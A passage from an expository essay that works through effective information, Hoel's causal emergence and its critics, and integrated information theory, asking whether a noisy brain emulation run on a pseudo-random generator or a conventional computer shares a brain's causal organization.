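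EI = (1/n) Σ_s Σ_t P(t | set to s) log2[P(t | set to s) / P(t)],

where P(t) is the average probability of next state t over all the settings. Like Chalmers's conditionals, the measure covers states that the system would never reach by itself.

A bit that copies itself perfectly has an EI of log2(1/0.5) = 1 bit. For the noisy bit, each setting contributes 0.9 × log2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.5), or 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits. This is 1 bit minus the 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether the bit will flip. Over ten steps, the noisy bit's EI is about 0.008 bits, because by then its value barely depends on its starting value.

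Both noise and degeneracy lower EI. Degeneracy is Hoel's term for different states leading to the same next state. For example, a bit that always becomes 0 is perfectly predictable, but its EI is 0 because its next state doesn't depend on the state it was set to.

EI measures the strength of a system's organization, not its pattern. A bit that flips with probability 0.9 has the same EI as one that flips with probability 0.1, and a bit that always flips has the same EI as one that never does, so equal EI is no evidence that two systems share an organization.

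### How grouping can raise the measure

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) showed in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* that grouping states can raise EI, even though it usually throws information away. They called this gain causal emergence. One of their examples has six AND gates in three pairs. Both gates in a pair take their inputs from the two gates of another pair, so a pair turns on only if both gates it reads were on. This is true in one of the four possible settings of those gates, so the pair's next state gives 0.811 bits of information about them. The three pairs together give 2.43 bits.

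We can also treat each pair as a single unit that counts as on when both gates are on. An experimenter then turns each unit on half the time, and every unit perfectly copies the one it reads, so EI rises to 3 bits.

That example is deterministic, but Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives a noisy one, a chain with eight states. Each of the first seven states leads to one of those seven at random, and the eighth always leads to itself. The EI is about 0.54 bits (Hoel rounds it to 0.55). If we group the first seven states into one, the chain has two states that each lead to themselves, and its EI is 1 bit. The random jumps still happen, but only within the group.

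### Where the extra information comes from

The experimenter chooses the eighth state one time in eight in the ungrouped chain and one time in two in the grouped chain. The whole gain comes from this change in weights. With the original weights, the grouped chain also has 0.54 bits. If the experimenter instead chooses the eighth state half the time and each of the others one time in fourteen, the ungrouped chain also has 1 bit.

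The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* that the weight of a group should be the sum of its members' weights. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then implies that grouping can never add information. Hoel replies in *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson misunderstood the theory. His later papers defend the equal weights with the example of a light switch. Someone testing a switch tries on and off, without weighting the two positions by the atoms involved. That is sensible for a switch, but it makes the gain depend partly on what the experimenter chooses to try.

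Eberhardt and Lee object that the groups can combine states with different effects. In a second version of Hoel's chain, the first seven states have different effects. The first never leads to the sixth or seventh, while the fourth leads to one of them three times out of seven. Grouping all seven still raises EI, from 0.81 bits to 1 bit. Setting the system to this group means averaging over interventions that do different things. They compare the group to total cholesterol, whose effect on the heart depends on how much of each kind of cholesterol it contains.

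They also found that the best grouping can depend on the length of a step. In one three-state example, maximizing EI for a single step groups two of the states, while maximizing it for two steps groups none. A grouping that changes with the length of the step is a poor candidate for the organization a mind depends on.

The emulated bit's value is an extreme example of a group whose members have different effects. A brain's neural state is another, if the underlying molecules determine whether each neurotransmitter release occurs.

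Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, objects on metaphysical grounds that any intervention on a group of states is also an intervention on some state inside it, so grouping changes only the description and creates no new causal power. He thinks Hoel has found a useful way to tell when a coarse description is more informative. He adds that if causation is nothing more than patterns of this kind, that may be all the emergence anyone needs.

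### Hoel's revision

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) replaced EI with two simpler quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of its effect given that cause. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability of the same effect when the system starts from some other state. The system's score is its average sufficiency plus its average necessity, minus 1. A perfect copying bit scores 1, and the noisy bit scores 0.82 + 0.82 − 1 = 0.64. Hoel also uses an information-based version, which equals EI divided by its maximum possible value, log2 n.

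Suppose eight states form two blocks of four, and each state leads at random to any state in its own block. Treating each block as one state leaves EI at 1 bit, so there is no emergence under the 2013 theory. But the new score rises from 1/3 to 1, because it divides EI by its maximum, which falls from 3 bits to 1.

The revision also answers the complaint about weights. *Quantifying emergent complexity*, the published version (Hoel, 2026), reports that gains can appear even when states are weighted by how often the system visits them. *Consilience in Causation* similarly reports causal emergence under more than a dozen measures of causation, of which EI was the most conservative. In the first eight-state chain, if we keep the original weights, grouping raises the score from 0.18 to 0.54, but only because the maximum falls from 3 bits to 1. The information stays at 0.54 bits. Whether a cause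 becomes stronger because we distinguish fewer alternatives is open to dispute.

Hoel now credits each level in a series of increasingly coarse descriptions with what it adds to the score, instead of picking out a single best level. He discards groupings whose tables misdescribe the underlying system.

### Levels in a computer and in a brain

We can apply these measures to the full state (x, s) of the emulated bit and its generator. The generator's steps can be reversed, so each of the 4.3 billion pairs has a different successor and the EI is 32 bits, the maximum. If we group the pairs by x and average over the generator's states, we get the noisy bit's table and an EI of 0.531 bits. This grouping lowers the score in Hoel's revision from 1 to 0.53.

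So the description under which the emulation matches the noisy bit does not count as adding causal power. Dewhurst describes List and Pivato's emergent chance as something like the opposite of Hoel's emergence.

A physical computer also has a noisy level below the digital one. Electrons jitter in its transistors, but the circuits treat a range of voltages as a 1, so the jitter rarely changes a value. On Hoel's account, causal power would increase from the electrons to the digital circuits and then decrease from the circuits to the emulated bit.

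If molecular laws are deterministic and reversible, as in classical mechanics, an isolated brain would have the highest possible scores at the molecular level, and grouping molecules into neurons could only lower them. Hoel accepts that causal emergence vanishes under such conditions, but replies that even if all uncertainty were only ignorance, a model without uncertainty would have to include the entire universe, and then nobody could intervene from outside.

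That reply is reasonable for brains, which exchange heat with their surroundings, but it doesn't work for the emulated bit, which is a small, closed, deterministic machine that anyone with access to its memory can alter. So on Hoel's theory, the neural level could add causal power in a brain while its counterpart in the emulation added none. A functionalist can accept this and deny that it has anything to do with the mind, because a mind might depend on a pattern at a level where EI is low. Integrated information theory is harder to set aside, because it ties causal power directly to consciousness.

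### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from properties it takes every experience to have, such as being specific, unitary and definite, and looks for physical systems whose causes and effects have corresponding properties. The current version appeared in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), which Albantakis and colleagues published in a journal in 2023. As *Integrated information theory* (2026) explains, the calculation gives a number, φ_s, for how integrated a system is; a structure of causes and effects; and a number, Φ, for that whole structure.

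The calculation begins with a table of transition probabilities for a system's units. The table has to meet the independence condition, so any noise that units share must come from a unit of its own. For each possible next state, the theory computes

p × log2(p/q),

where p is the state's probability given the present state, and q is its average probability over all present states. It selects the next state with the largest result. For the noisy bit at 0, that is 0, with a value of 0.9 × log2(0.9/0.5) = 0.76. A perfect copying bit scores 1. A similar calculation looks backwards for the most specific cause. The theory then cuts the system where a cut makes the least difference, and φ_s measures what the cut destroys.

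Noise enters the formula twice, since it brings p closer to q and also multiplies the result by a smaller p. The second effect becomes severe in large systems. For n independent noisy bits, p is 0.9^n for the most likely next state, and the formula gives

0.9^n × n × 0.848.

This rises to about 2.96 at nine or ten bits and then falls. Fifty noisy bits score 0.22, less than a single one, while fifty perfect bits score 50. (Independent bits have no integration, so φ_s is 0 in both cases. The example only shows what noise does to the quantity that a cut would act on.)

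A synapse-by-synapse description of a brain would score low on this formula, and a coarser description might score higher. *Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) extended the 2013 argument from EI to integrated information, which can also be higher for groups than for their parts. According to IIT, the level with the highest value is the one that matters for consciousness. Hoel's dissertation, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016), leaves open whether the peak in a brain is at neurons, small groups of neurons or whole regions.

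### Holding the generator still

The 2023 version of IIT treats units outside the system being evaluated as background. To find the system's effects, it holds these units in their actual current state. To find the system's causes, it uses the current state of all units, inside and outside the system, to calculate how probable each earlier state of the background was.

To see what this means for an emulation, imagine a chip with a separate physical part for each emulated unit, and another for the generator. A system with a part that the rest cannot affect has a φ_s of zero, so a generator that runs on its own can't belong to the same conscious system as the units it drives. It has to be background. (A generator that produces a number only when a spike asks for one does depend on the network, so it might be inside.)

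If the generator is held at its present state, the emulated bit is no longer noisy. The result then also depends on whether the bit uses the flip or the coin-toss mechanism.

| Treatment of the generator | Flip mechanism | Coin-toss mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged over | 0.76 on every step | 0.76 on every step |
| Held at its present state | 1 on every step | 1 on 80 percent of steps, 0 on the rest |

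The zeros come from steps on which the coin toss sets the bit to the same value whatever it was before. Similarly, a spike would make no difference at an emulated synapse on a step when the generator's current number prevents a release. With a release probability of 0.1, nine connections in ten would have no effect at any given moment, and the tenth would be certain to transmit a spike. Averaging over the generator would instead give a weak connection at every synapse. Which treatment gives the network a higher Φ would depend on the wiring, and nobody seems to have calculated it.

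In a brain, the molecules responsible for the noise are inside the neurons. If a neuron counts as one unit, these molecules are details of that unit rather than background, and the 2013 method for grouping states would average over them. An engineer could imitate this by building a generator into each artificial synapse. Using an external quantum device instead would not help, because IIT would hold that device at its present state too. So on this theory, it matters where the noise comes from, not whether it is truly random.

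### The hardware objection

Most proposed emulations would run on conventional computers rather than on a chip like that, and supporters of IIT have a separate reason for denying that these computers could share a brain's structure. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay and colleagues (2024) compared a small network of on-off units with a basic stored-program computer that simulated it exactly. The two did the same things, but according to IIT their structures of causes and effects were different. This conclusion did not depend on what function the network computed, and the researchers extended it to a computer that simulates the neurons of a human brain.

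IIT evaluates the hardware's causes and effects, not those described by the program. In a brain, a neuron acts on its neighbours through physical connections. A conventional computer emulating the brain stores each connection as a number in memory, and the same few circuits read these numbers, do the arithmetic and store the results for every neuron in turn. The physical wiring of these circuits looks nothing like the brain's, and loading a different program does not change it.

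This objection does not depend on noise. It would apply equally to an emulation of a brain that had no noise. Connecting the computer to a source of perfect quantum randomness would not answer it, because the simulated neurons would still be numbers that a processor updates. A chip with physically connected artificial neurons could avoid the objection even if it used a pseudo-random generator.

### The functionalist reply

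A functionalist can answer that a connection through a processor is still a causal connection. If the memory cell for one simulated neuron had held a different value, the cells for the neurons it excites would have changed as the table requires. This satisfies Chalmers's conditionals, regardless of how many circuits the influence passes through. Supporters of IIT think the route matters because they take consciousness to be a structure of physical causes. *Integrated information theory* describes the theory as "canonically non-computational", so the two sides disagree about which organization a mind needs, whether or not random numbers are involved.

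Functionalists therefore often turn to gradual replacement, as in Chalmers's story of Joe. IIT implies that if the chips in Joe's head were tiny conventional computers, and one large machine finally took over all their programs, his experience could shrink or disappear along the way without any change in what he said about it. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) uses variations of this thought experiment against supporters of IIT who reject functionalism, though he doesn't defend functionalism as a complete theory. A supporter of IIT can accept this consequence, since the theory already separates what a system does from what it experiences, but then the person's own reports would stop being evidence about their experience.

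In one version of this case, a living brain keeps all its neurons, but its synapses are connected to an outside box of random numbers. The box need not change the probability of anything the person might do or say. But IIT would hold the box fixed in its present state, whereas it averaged over the molecules, so it would assign the brain a different structure and presumably a different experience.
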